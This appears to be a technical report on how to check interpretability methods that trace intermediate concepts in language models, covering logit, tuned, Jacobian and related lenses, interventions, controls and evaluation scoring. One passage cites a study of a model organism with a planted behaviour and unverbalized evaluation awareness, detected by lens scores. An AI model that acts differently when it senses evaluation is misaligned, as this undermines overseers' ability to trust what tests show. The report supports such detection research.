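# How to check methods that trace information flow inside language models

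## What the methods observe and what has to be checked

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers can record all of them, but the values aren't labeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they represent and how the model uses them to produce its output. Some of its tools turn an intermediate state of the model into a list of words. Others trace information from one word of the prompt to another, or diagram the steps behind a single answer.

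The output of these tools is often easy to read and looks sensible, but it can still be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's use in AI safety and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries. The model then keeps a running vector at each token position, and this running vector is called the residual stream.

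A stack of layers updates the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, which works within one position at a time. (MLP is short for "multi-layer perceptron"; some papers write "feed-forward network".) Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as two additions. Let x stand for the vectors at all positions as they enter a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

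x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ to the next layer. Each part adds its output to the stream, so the vector that comes out at the end is the starting vector plus the contributions of every attention and MLP part along the way.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In models that generate text, attention lets a position take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. In this report, "activation" means the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position.

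### Following one prompt

The Alignment Forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* uses the example prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". The correct completion is "Tokyo". A person would get there in two steps, from sushi to Japan and from Japan to its capital, but "Japan" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) call this kind of question a two-hop prompt and the missing middle term its bridge entity. A bridge entity is one kind of intermediate concept, which is something the model must work out on the way to an answer.

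Suppose every word is one token. At the start, the vector at "sushi" encodes little more than the word itself. Attention can add information from "capital" and "country", which come earlier, but not from "originated", which comes later. The MLPs can then add associations learned in training, such as Japan. But the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", and MLPs cannot move information between positions, so attention has to carry something there from "sushi". It may carry "Japan", which later layers combine with "capital" to give "Tokyo". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at an earlier position, and above that layer the probability of the final answer rose at a later position.

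A model could also reach "Tokyo" without using Japan as an intermediate step. Sushi and Tokyo often appear together in text, so training may have linked them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude such shortcuts. They discarded every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 test cases. On questions where a model could supply each of the two facts separately, the best models combined them correctly about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year.

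Newer models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in 128 of 128 attempts, without writing out any steps. A small model, though, may have no intermediate concept to find. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, barely develop this ability on two-hop questions about birth years.

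Both explanations can be true at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found both a two-step path through Texas and a shortcut operating alongside it.

So "Japan" is a reasonable guess about what a model contains, but it needs testing. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, on the token "sushi", one lens (a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of words) first surfaces "Japan" at layer 2, while another first surfaces it at layer 14. Even if the layer 2 readout is correct, it doesn't show that the model has begun to answer the question. It might reflect only word association, and a prompt about the price of sushi might produce it too.

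### Terms for the tools and the tests

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers interpret as representing one concept, such as Japan. They treat the concept as more strongly present the further an activation extends along the direction.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations, such as whether a prompt concerns Japan or Spain. If the probe is linear, its weights give a direction in activation space. A probe can score highly just by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to give the words random labels and see how well a probe learns those labels.

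A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, drawn from a dictionary with many more features than the activation has dimensions. Its training rewards close reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Nobody picks the features beforehand, so people or other models have to name them afterwards, usually from the texts that activate them.

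An intervention changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component or direction, or replaces it with an uninformative value. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run.

A negative control is a case in which a sound method should find nothing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a clear example. When Claude models were told to concentrate on a topic such as citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, a lens surfaced a fruit on a substantial share of trials. In the control, which omitted the instruction to concentrate, the rate was about zero.

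### Four claims about "Japan"

A statement like "the model represents Japan at layer 14" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that a tool can decode "Japan" from the activation. A readout supports this if it shows "Japan" when the prompt mentions sushi but not when it mentions paella. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with this kind of substitution, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The internal score for the bridge entity, here Stevie Wonder, was higher with the matching prompt than with an altered one in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

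Testing whether the model uses "Japan" requires an intervention. If the model does use it, replacing the direction for Japan with the one for Spain, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, should change the answer from "Tokyo" to "Madrid". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies such a swap to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, the swap produced the predicted new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The new answer has to match the prediction, because a model that only stops answering "Tokyo" may simply have been damaged by the intervention.

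A claim about the route covers where the information came from and how it travelled, for instance that "Japan" arises at "sushi" and attention carries it to "is". The order in which concepts become readable can be misleading evidence for the route. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity, on which the answer supposedly depended, became readable at the subject's position only at layer 5.6. They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions. Disturbing one stage and measuring the effect on the next gives better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas also weakened, while those that promote naming a capital stayed largely unchanged.

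The hardest claim to support is that a stated set of parts, called a circuit, accounts for the behaviour. The basic test is to disable everything outside the circuit and compare what remains with the whole model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual criteria: how closely the circuit approximates the full network's behaviour, whether it leaves out parts that matter, and whether it includes parts that do not. A path that passes the test for use may still not account for the whole behaviour. The model does use the path through Texas, for example, but a circuit containing only that path would omit the shortcut. The review also cites work in which circuits matched a model well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual prompts.

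### Why decoding does not show use

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many papers describe one kind of evidence in language that fits another. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because some earlier concept could affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will be the same on new kinds of prompt.

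*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a method can decode information from a representation even when the model's answer doesn't depend on that representation. In one experiment, the model received a passage in Spanish with one of several tasks, and a lens surfaced the word "Spanish" in every task. The experimenters then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and when asked to notice a French sentence inserted into the text, it still did. Across eight passages, the lens surfaced the language name at similar rates in all the tasks, but the swap controlled the answer in only some tasks.

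The model needs some information about the language to write Spanish, but the experiment shows that the continuation does not depend on the particular direction the lens reads. A claim about use therefore has to name the direction and the task, because "the model uses the language of the passage" would be true in every one of these cases, whether or not the model uses the direction the lens reads.

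Probing and patching can also disagree about where information matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. The final-layer result is possible because layers add to the residual stream, so information can stay readable after the last part of the model that needed it.

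A probe may detect something the model uses and still get much of its score from other information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into sparse-autoencoder features and separates those that affect both the probe and the model's output from those that affect only the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the output substantially more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features.

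### Why validation is hard

Nobody has the true account of how a trained model works, so findings cannot be checked against it. Barez and colleagues point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The weights are fully available, but they are billions of unexplained numbers.

Without an answer key, people judge a finding by whether it makes sense, which is a poor guide. Sharkey and colleagues review cases in which people found plausible meanings for arbitrarily chosen directions. In one study of the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scores for written feature descriptions can be high even for random structure. The same doubt applies to "Japan" in a readout, because the reader already knows that Japan is the right intermediate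 and may pick it out of a list of otherwise meaningless words.

Interventions help, but they can set an activation to a value the model would never produce by itself, and the model may then behave unusually for that reason alone. Researchers can check a method's results against small models whose workings are known, but these are much simpler than the models people care about. For large models, the remaining way to check a finding is to test whether it correctly predicts something that the researcher did not use to arrive at it.

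### The order of work

The following sequence suits most checks, with the sushi prompt as the example.

1. State the claim so that it can fail. "The model knows about Japan" cannot. "At layers 10 to 20, the Japan direction at the token 'sushi' determines which capital this model names" can. Fix the labels at this stage as well; Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature names and groupings before they measured the effect of any intervention.

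2. Choose a tool that can answer that claim. A lens or a probe can support a claim about decoding. A claim about use needs an intervention, and a claim about a route needs one aimed at the connection between stages.

3. Test the tool on known cases. Use prompts with an undisputed intermediate concept, and confirm first that the model answers them correctly, since a wrong answer gives little reason to expect the intermediate at all. If the tool misses "Mars" in a question about the fourth planet, its silence about "Japan" means little.

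4. Intervene, with the expected output written down in advance. Swapping Japan for Spain should give "Madrid". A lower probability for "Tokyo" is weaker evidence.

5. Run the controls. Change the activation by the same amount along a random direction, and try the readout on prompts where sushi appears but its country of origin does not matter. If "Japan" is just as strong there, the readout reflects association.

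6. Compare with another tool, preferably one built on a different principle. Sharkey and colleagues hold that a conflicting description from a second method invalidates the hypothesis. That seems a little strict, as the second method may be the one at fault, but a conflict does send the researcher back to an earlier step. Agreement is worth less when the tools are close relatives. The two lenses that place "Japan" at layers 2 and 14 differ only in how they compute one backward pass, so they could easily share a mistake.

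## Reading a layer as words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Each lens ranks the whole vocabulary for a given activation, and the user normally looks at the top ten or so words. Different lenses can give quite different lists for the same activation, so anyone judging a readout needs to know which lens produced it and what that lens computes.

Call the residual stream after the last layer z, the activation at some earlier layer h, and the unembedding W. The matrix W has one row per token, and a token's score is the product of its row with the rescaled z. The model's next-token probabilities are therefore

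softmax(W · norm(z))

where norm is the rescaling step before the unembedding and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The main lenses put something computed from h in place of z:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A·h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which stay the same for every prompt. The lenses differ in how they obtain A and b.

### The logit lens

The simplest choice is to set A to the identity matrix and b to zero, which means applying the unembedding to h as it stands. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the additive structure of the residual stream. In this notation,

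z = h + (everything the later layers add)

and the logit lens drops the bracket. Its readout is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers contributed nothing.

The logit lens relies on a model keeping to similar coordinates from layer to layer. Real transformers mostly do, probably because each layer only adds to the stream and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. If a model instead rotated its vectors at every layer and corrected for the rotation later, it would give the same answers as an ordinary model, but the logit lens would return gibberish. On GPT-2, the readouts often look like successive guesses. For a text that breaks off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess is "oreceptor" before it settles on "oregressive".

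The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open language models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also found a systematic bias. Averaged over a large body of text, a good lens should give each token about the same probability as the model's output does, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, which differ about 75-fold in size, differed by 0.0068 bits. If a biased lens favours a token on every prompt, seeing that token is little evidence about the current prompt.

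### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the logit lens in two ways. They add a constant vector b in place of the later layers' updates, which the logit lens leaves out even though they are not zero on average. They also multiply h by a matrix A that translates it into the final layer's coordinates, because the coordinates drift from layer to layer.

For each layer, training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the model's own final prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it equals zero when they match. The model's weights stay frozen, and training needs no labeled data. A starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens and moves away from it only where that improves the match. The published recipe uses 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

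The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens at every depth, but this is a weakness when looking for intermediate concepts, because its training target contains the answer and not the steps towards it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. With layers numbered so that the last is 100, the tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards, while "Mars" appears lower down, if at all.

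The same paper reports that in the first third of the layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's trained matrix is effectively still the identity, and almost all of the difference from the logit lens comes from the constant b. Because b is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens predicts better at those depths mainly by giving more probability to tokens that are common in general.

### The Jacobian lens

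The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its matrix from the model's later layers instead of a training target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026.

Suppose a researcher changes one entry of h by a tiny amount. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the entries of z, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of z per unit of change in entry j of h. Since the layers are not linear, the table is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. The J-lens uses the average:

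J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t) over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

In the common notation, A is J and b is zero. Setting J to the identity gives exactly the logit lens, which is a handy first test of any implementation.

The average includes later positions because a concept can be available long before the model is likely to output it. For example, "Japan" is unlikely to come right after "sushi", but it may well appear a sentence later. A J-lens readout therefore lists words that the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average over many contexts.

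The J-lens also deals with the rotation problem. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, consider rewriting a layer in different coordinates. If h is replaced by M·h, where M is any invertible matrix, and the later weights compensate, the model still computes the same function. Its average Jacobian becomes J·M⁻¹, and since J·M⁻¹·M·h equals J·h, the J-lens readout stays the same, whereas the logit lens readout can change.

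### A toy case

We can show what the averaging does using a model with two-entry activations and a three-token vocabulary, leaving out the rescaling step. The activation is h = (2, 0), and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "Japan" and (0.6, 0.6) for "Tokyo".

Suppose two prompts give the Jacobians [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and [[−1, 1], [1, −1]], where each inner bracket is a row. Their average is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The scores are as follows.

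| What multiplies h | Result | "the" | "Japan" | "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (logit lens) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Jacobian from the first prompt | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Jacobian from the second prompt | (−2, 2) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average Jacobian (J-lens) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

The logit lens ranks "the" first because the early layer happens to store Japan in the entry that the final layer uses for "the". The first prompt's Jacobian corrects this but ranks "Tokyo" first, perhaps because that prompt asked for a capital, so a stronger Japan activation made "Tokyo" more likely. In the second prompt, the same activation does not promote "Tokyo". It promotes "Japan" in both prompts, so averaging the two Jacobians preserves the effect on "Japan" and weakens the effect on "Tokyo".

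The explainer *J-Space* (2026) shows a similar difference in a real model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and as the top concept from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

### Why regression skips ahead and a Jacobian mostly doesn't

The tuned lens and the J-lens each replace the later layers with one linear map, but they return very different words because they derive that map differently. The tuned lens uses regression to predict what the final layer usually contains for a given h, so its output includes whatever the later layers go on to compute from h. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures how the final layer would change if h changed very slightly.

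To illustrate the difference, let j be the amount of "Japan" in an activation, equal to 1 in the 1% of passages that concern Japan and 0 in the rest. The later layers pass j on unchanged. They also contain a unit that adds 2 × (j − 0.5) of "Tokyo" to the output, but only when j exceeds 0.5. The unit therefore adds 1 in passages about Japan and 0 elsewhere.

A regression of "Tokyo" on j fits a perfect line with a slope of 1, so when j is 1 it gives "Tokyo" the same score as "Japan". In the Jacobian, the unit's slope is 2 in passages about Japan and 0 in all others, where a tiny change in j cannot lift the unit over its threshold. The slope for "Japan" is 1 in every passage. Averaging the Jacobian over all passages therefore gives "Japan" a score of 1 and "Tokyo" a score of 0.02.

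The J-lens leaves out later computation only to the extent that this computation is nonlinear and inactive on most of the text used for fitting. In the example, if the later layers added "Tokyo" in proportion to j, with no threshold, the Jacobian would also have a slope of 1 and would skip ahead just as the regression does. If the fitting text were all about Japan, the average slope would be 2. The later computation for most specific facts probably is nonlinear and inactive on most text, but this is less clear for associations that come up all the time.

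Regression has a second problem. If two concepts tend to occur together in text, a regression can use one to predict the other even when the model never uses one to compute the other. The Jacobian avoids this because it is a derivative, which measures only effects that pass through the model.

### How to fit a J-lens

Fitting needs ordinary text with no labels. The default in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. For each passage:

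1. Run the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of z, place a gradient of 1 on that entry at every position, and backpropagate. This single backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer at once, with the effects on all target positions added together. Since attention cannot carry information backwards in the text, targets that precede the source contribute zero.
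3. Repeat for every entry of z, then average the rows over source positions.

The last step is to average the matrices over passages.

The formula in the paper averages over target positions, while the procedure sums over them. For passages of equal length, this difference changes J only by a constant factor, which the rescaling step removes. Murphy and Brostow write the sum into the definition. Averaging over the targets of each source position first is not equivalent, because it gives a source near the end of the passage, which has only a few targets, as much weight as one near the beginning.

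Some smaller choices affect how clean the readouts are. By default, z is the residual stream one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes adds noisy tokens. The published collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* does the same and also skips the first four positions of each passage, where activations tend to be unusually large. The paper reports that its qualitative results also hold when the targets are restricted to the present position or to future positions, and when the attention pattern is held fixed.

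### The J-space

The lens assigns a direction to every token. If u is a token's row in the unembedding, the token's J-lens vector is v = Jᵀ·u, and its score for an activation h is the dot product v·h. Once the rescaling step's fixed weights are folded into u, the step only divides all the scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In the toy case, the vectors are (0, 1) for "the", (1, 0) for "Japan" and (0.6, 0.6) for "Tokyo".

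A real vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries, so the J-lens vectors can add up to any activation in many different ways. Even in the toy case, the activation (3, 1) equals both 3 × "Japan" + 1 × "the" and 2 × "Japan" + 1.67 × "Tokyo". So it is meaningless to say that an activation "is made of" certain words without further restrictions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* sets two limits on how vectors may be combined. A combination may use at most k vectors, with k usually no more than 25, and it may add vectors but not subtract them. The J-space is the set of all activations that satisfy both conditions. Geometrically, it is a large collection of narrow cones, one for each choice of k tokens. Despite its name, it is not a vector space, because when k is 25 the sum of two points in it can need 50 vectors and so fall outside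 it.

Most activations lie outside the J-space. The paper splits each one into the nearest point inside, called its J-space component, and a remainder. With k = 1 in the toy case, the nearest point to (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is pure "Japan", and the remainder is (0, 1). A real model has too many sets of 25 tokens to try them all, so an algorithm called gradient pursuit picks vectors one at a time and finds an approximate answer. Anyone reimplementing this will find that the definition in words rules out negative amounts, but the formal appendix writes the component as a projection that would allow them.

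The limit of 25 comes from an experiment in *J-Space*. The experimenters added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction did, which happened after about 25 vectors in the middle layers. The resulting component accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, so a J-lens readout leaves out most of what an activation contains.

Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" more loosely to mean the whole arrangement of J-lens vectors, with no limit on how many to combine. A percentage "in the J-space" makes sense only under the stricter definition.

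### Cleaner Jacobians: the R-lens and the J++ lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. This may be because early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or because errors build up as the Jacobian is computed back through so many layers. The R-lens, which surfaced "Japan" at layer 2 in the sushi prompt, is an attempt to fix the second problem.

The R-lens uses the same averaging and text as the J-lens, but changes the backward pass at three kinds of component. The rules for these changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* lists the factors that each rule holds constant.

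The first rule applies to the model's rescaling steps, which divide a vector x by its size r. It treats r as a constant when taking the derivative. Otherwise, the derivative along x would be zero and the signal would vanish, because doubling x also doubles r and leaves the result unchanged.

The second rule applies to the MLPs, which in many current models use the function g × σ(g), where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary slope of this function is σ(g) plus a term for the change in σ(g). The rule drops that term and uses σ(g) as the slope.

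These MLPs also multiply two quantities. An ordinary derivative attributes the whole product to each quantity, which counts it twice, so the third rule attributes half to each.

With all three, multiplying each of the component's inputs by its new coefficient and adding the results gives exactly the component's output, so nothing is lost or counted twice in the backward pass. The forward pass doesn't change, so a J-lens and an R-lens for the same model apply to identical activations.

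However, the R-lens matrix is no longer a derivative, so unlike a J-lens readout, an R-lens readout can't strictly be described as the average effect of a small change. If an R-lens produces words in early layers where a J-lens produces noise, this suggests that the information was there and the J-lens did not show it, but not that the model uses the information at that depth.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. The plain J-lens gives every source position equal weight, and some positions contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines them:

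J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + …

Weighting each cluster by its share of positions would give the ordinary average. The J++ lens instead learns the weights, which in practice mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace a J-lens without other changes. Its developers describe it as early work and report that it surfaces known intermediate concepts more reliably than either of its predecessors.

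Checking a result also involves asking how the weights were learned and which tokens the filter removes. If the weights were learned from prompts with known intermediate concepts, those prompts can't also be used to test the lens. A filtered token cannot appear in a readout even when it is correct.

### Limits that come with the construction

A lens can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" spans more than one token in the Claude models, so the J-lens shows it as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect the full word may well miss it. The ideas a lens can return also depend on the tokeniser. Qwen 3.6 27B has single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and a J-lens returned them on ambiguous sentences. An English-centred vocabulary has no single token for that idea.

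*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a partial remedy called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The experimenters average the activations at the end of those passages, subtract the average over all words, and correct for the fact that some directions vary more than others:

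template = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (average for this word − overall average)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λI is a small stabilising term. The result is the direction that best separates contexts in which the word is about to appear from contexts in which it isn't. This works equally well for words of any length, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word requires a few hundred runs of the model. Because the method relies on upcoming text, it also tends to skip ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The paper's "oracle lens" produces free-form phrases, so it has the problems of written descriptions in general.

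**One linear map for all contexts.** The J-lens treats dozens of nonlinear layers as a single matrix, which depends on the text it was averaged over. In the toy case the two prompts had equal weight, but "Tokyo" would have come first if more than five in six prompts had been of the first kind. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports a case in real models, where lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text indicated different languages for the same activation. As a control, it breaks down the unembedding matrix into features, which requires no text. The same feature dominated under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. Anyone claiming that a model "thinks in English" should at least refit the lens on another language first.

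A lens always returns a ranked list of tokens, even for a vector of pure noise, because softmax turns any vector into a ranking. The J-lens paper reports that even in the middle layers, the top tokens at some positions made no sense. These may be noise, concepts without a single-token name or content that people fail to recognise, and the paper does not establish which. A reader can just as easily see meaning where there is none. With 25 layers, 10 positions and the top 10 tokens at each, there are 2,500 entries to look at, and a plausible word may turn up by luck. *U-Space* (2026), which uses a J-lens to study uncertainty in language models, avoids part of this problem by fixing the layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth for every experiment.

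A readout can show which quantities are present, but not what computed them or how they relate. While Claude Opus 4.5 works on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. This is good evidence that the model passes through the intermediate results, but it doesn't show how the model adds or multiplies. Likewise, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model got "eight" from "spider", and a readout with both "Japan" and "Tokyo" would look the same if the model had gone straight from sushi to Tokyo without using "Japan".

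The J-lens also misses whatever the model represents in other forms, such as the information that kept the Spanish passage in Spanish after the swap. A concept's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### What fitting costs

The logit lens needs no fitting. Fitting a tuned lens takes tens of millions of tokens, but the gradients only have to pass through the translator and the unembedding, not the model's layers. Fitting the Jacobian lens takes very little text but many backward passes, because each passage requires one for every entry of the activation.

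The model card *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* gives figures for fitting a lens to a model with about 950 billion parameters and activations of 6,144 entries. With 64 entries processed at a time, each passage took 96 backward passes and about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. The fit used 250 passages, split between two such machines, and took 18.6 hours. At the same rate, 1,000 passages on one machine would take about six days. Storage needs are modest, with one matrix for each of the 65 layers taking just under 10 gigabytes in total at four bytes per number.

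Far fewer than 1,000 passages are usually enough. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a J-lens fitted on only 10 passages beat the logit and tuned lenses at recovering known intermediate concepts, and more data brought modest gains. An independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 passages, as did the lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. On the 950-billion-parameter model, fitting on 25 passages would take under four hours on one machine. The small number is less surprising given that a 128-token passage contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so even 10 passages average over more than 80,000 Jacobians, although Jacobians from the same passage are far from independent.

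Fitting two lenses on separate halves of the text and comparing them takes little compute and helps show whether the number of passages was sufficient. For the 950-billion-parameter model, two lenses fitted on 125 passages each had a median similarity of 0.997 at the same layer, where 1 would mean an identical geometry. Such agreement shows only that more text of the same sort would change the lens little. It can't reveal a bias that both halves share, such as one from the language of the text.

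Fitting a lens on more passages won't help if it fails for a reason other than too little data. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* first fitted a J-lens on 30 passages and found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did. Refitting it on 150 passages left the results essentially unchanged.

Many users can skip the fitting. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, up to Llama 70B, each fitted to a particular version of the model. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B still worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, so some transfer between closely related models is plausible. But *U-Space* treats the average Jacobian as specific to a checkpoint. Refitting takes only 10 or 25 passages, so it is worth doing for a fine-tuned model to avoid a wrong conclusion.

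## Testing whether a lens reads correctly

The usual way to test a lens is to run it on prompts where people agree on the intermediate concept and count how often that concept appears in the readout. The Jacobian lens's developers did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the R-lens's developers built a similar test with five kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Concept the lens should show |
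|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Another language | The Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is" | small |
| Association | A passage about a woman whom strangers photograph while she shops | fame |
| Misspelling | "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Rhyme | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |

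### Setting up the test

The first step is to drop the questions that the model gets wrong, as the R-lens's developers did for the two-hop and foreign-language prompts. Questions written for one model may therefore not suit another. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the J-lens at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he advises writing questions that the model under test can answer without spelling out any steps.

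A model can answer correctly without representing the concept in a form the lens can read. In one experiment in the J-lens paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines all had about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept some track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Since a lens that shows no number in the first case hasn't failed, test prompts should require the model to do something further with the concept, as the planet question does with Mars.

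The next step is to choose the token position and layers before looking at any readouts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a model that had to think of a sport without naming it and wrote about a boot hitting a sphere. At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation. The paper states that it chose this layer and position because the probability there was high. That is fine for an illustration, but the example can't be used to estimate how often the lens works.

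Researchers also need to decide in advance which words count as hits, such as whether "Japanese" counts for "Japan". The choice can change the results a lot. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), J-lens scores based on one word list predicted a planted behaviour with a median AUC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. An extended list raised the median to 0.717.

The R-lens's developers score readouts by averaging pass@10 over layers. Pass@10 is the share of prompts where the concept is among the top ten tokens at a given layer. Suppose a model has 40 layers and, on one prompt, one lens has "Japan" in its top ten from layer 20 to layer 35, while another has it from layer 10 to layer 35. The first scores 16/40, or 0.40, and the second 26/40, or 0.65, even though the concept appears in both. The average therefore mostly measures how early and how steadily a lens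 shows a concept. Counting a hit at any layer would measure whether the lens shows the concept at all, but it would also give a noisy lens more chances to score a hit by luck.

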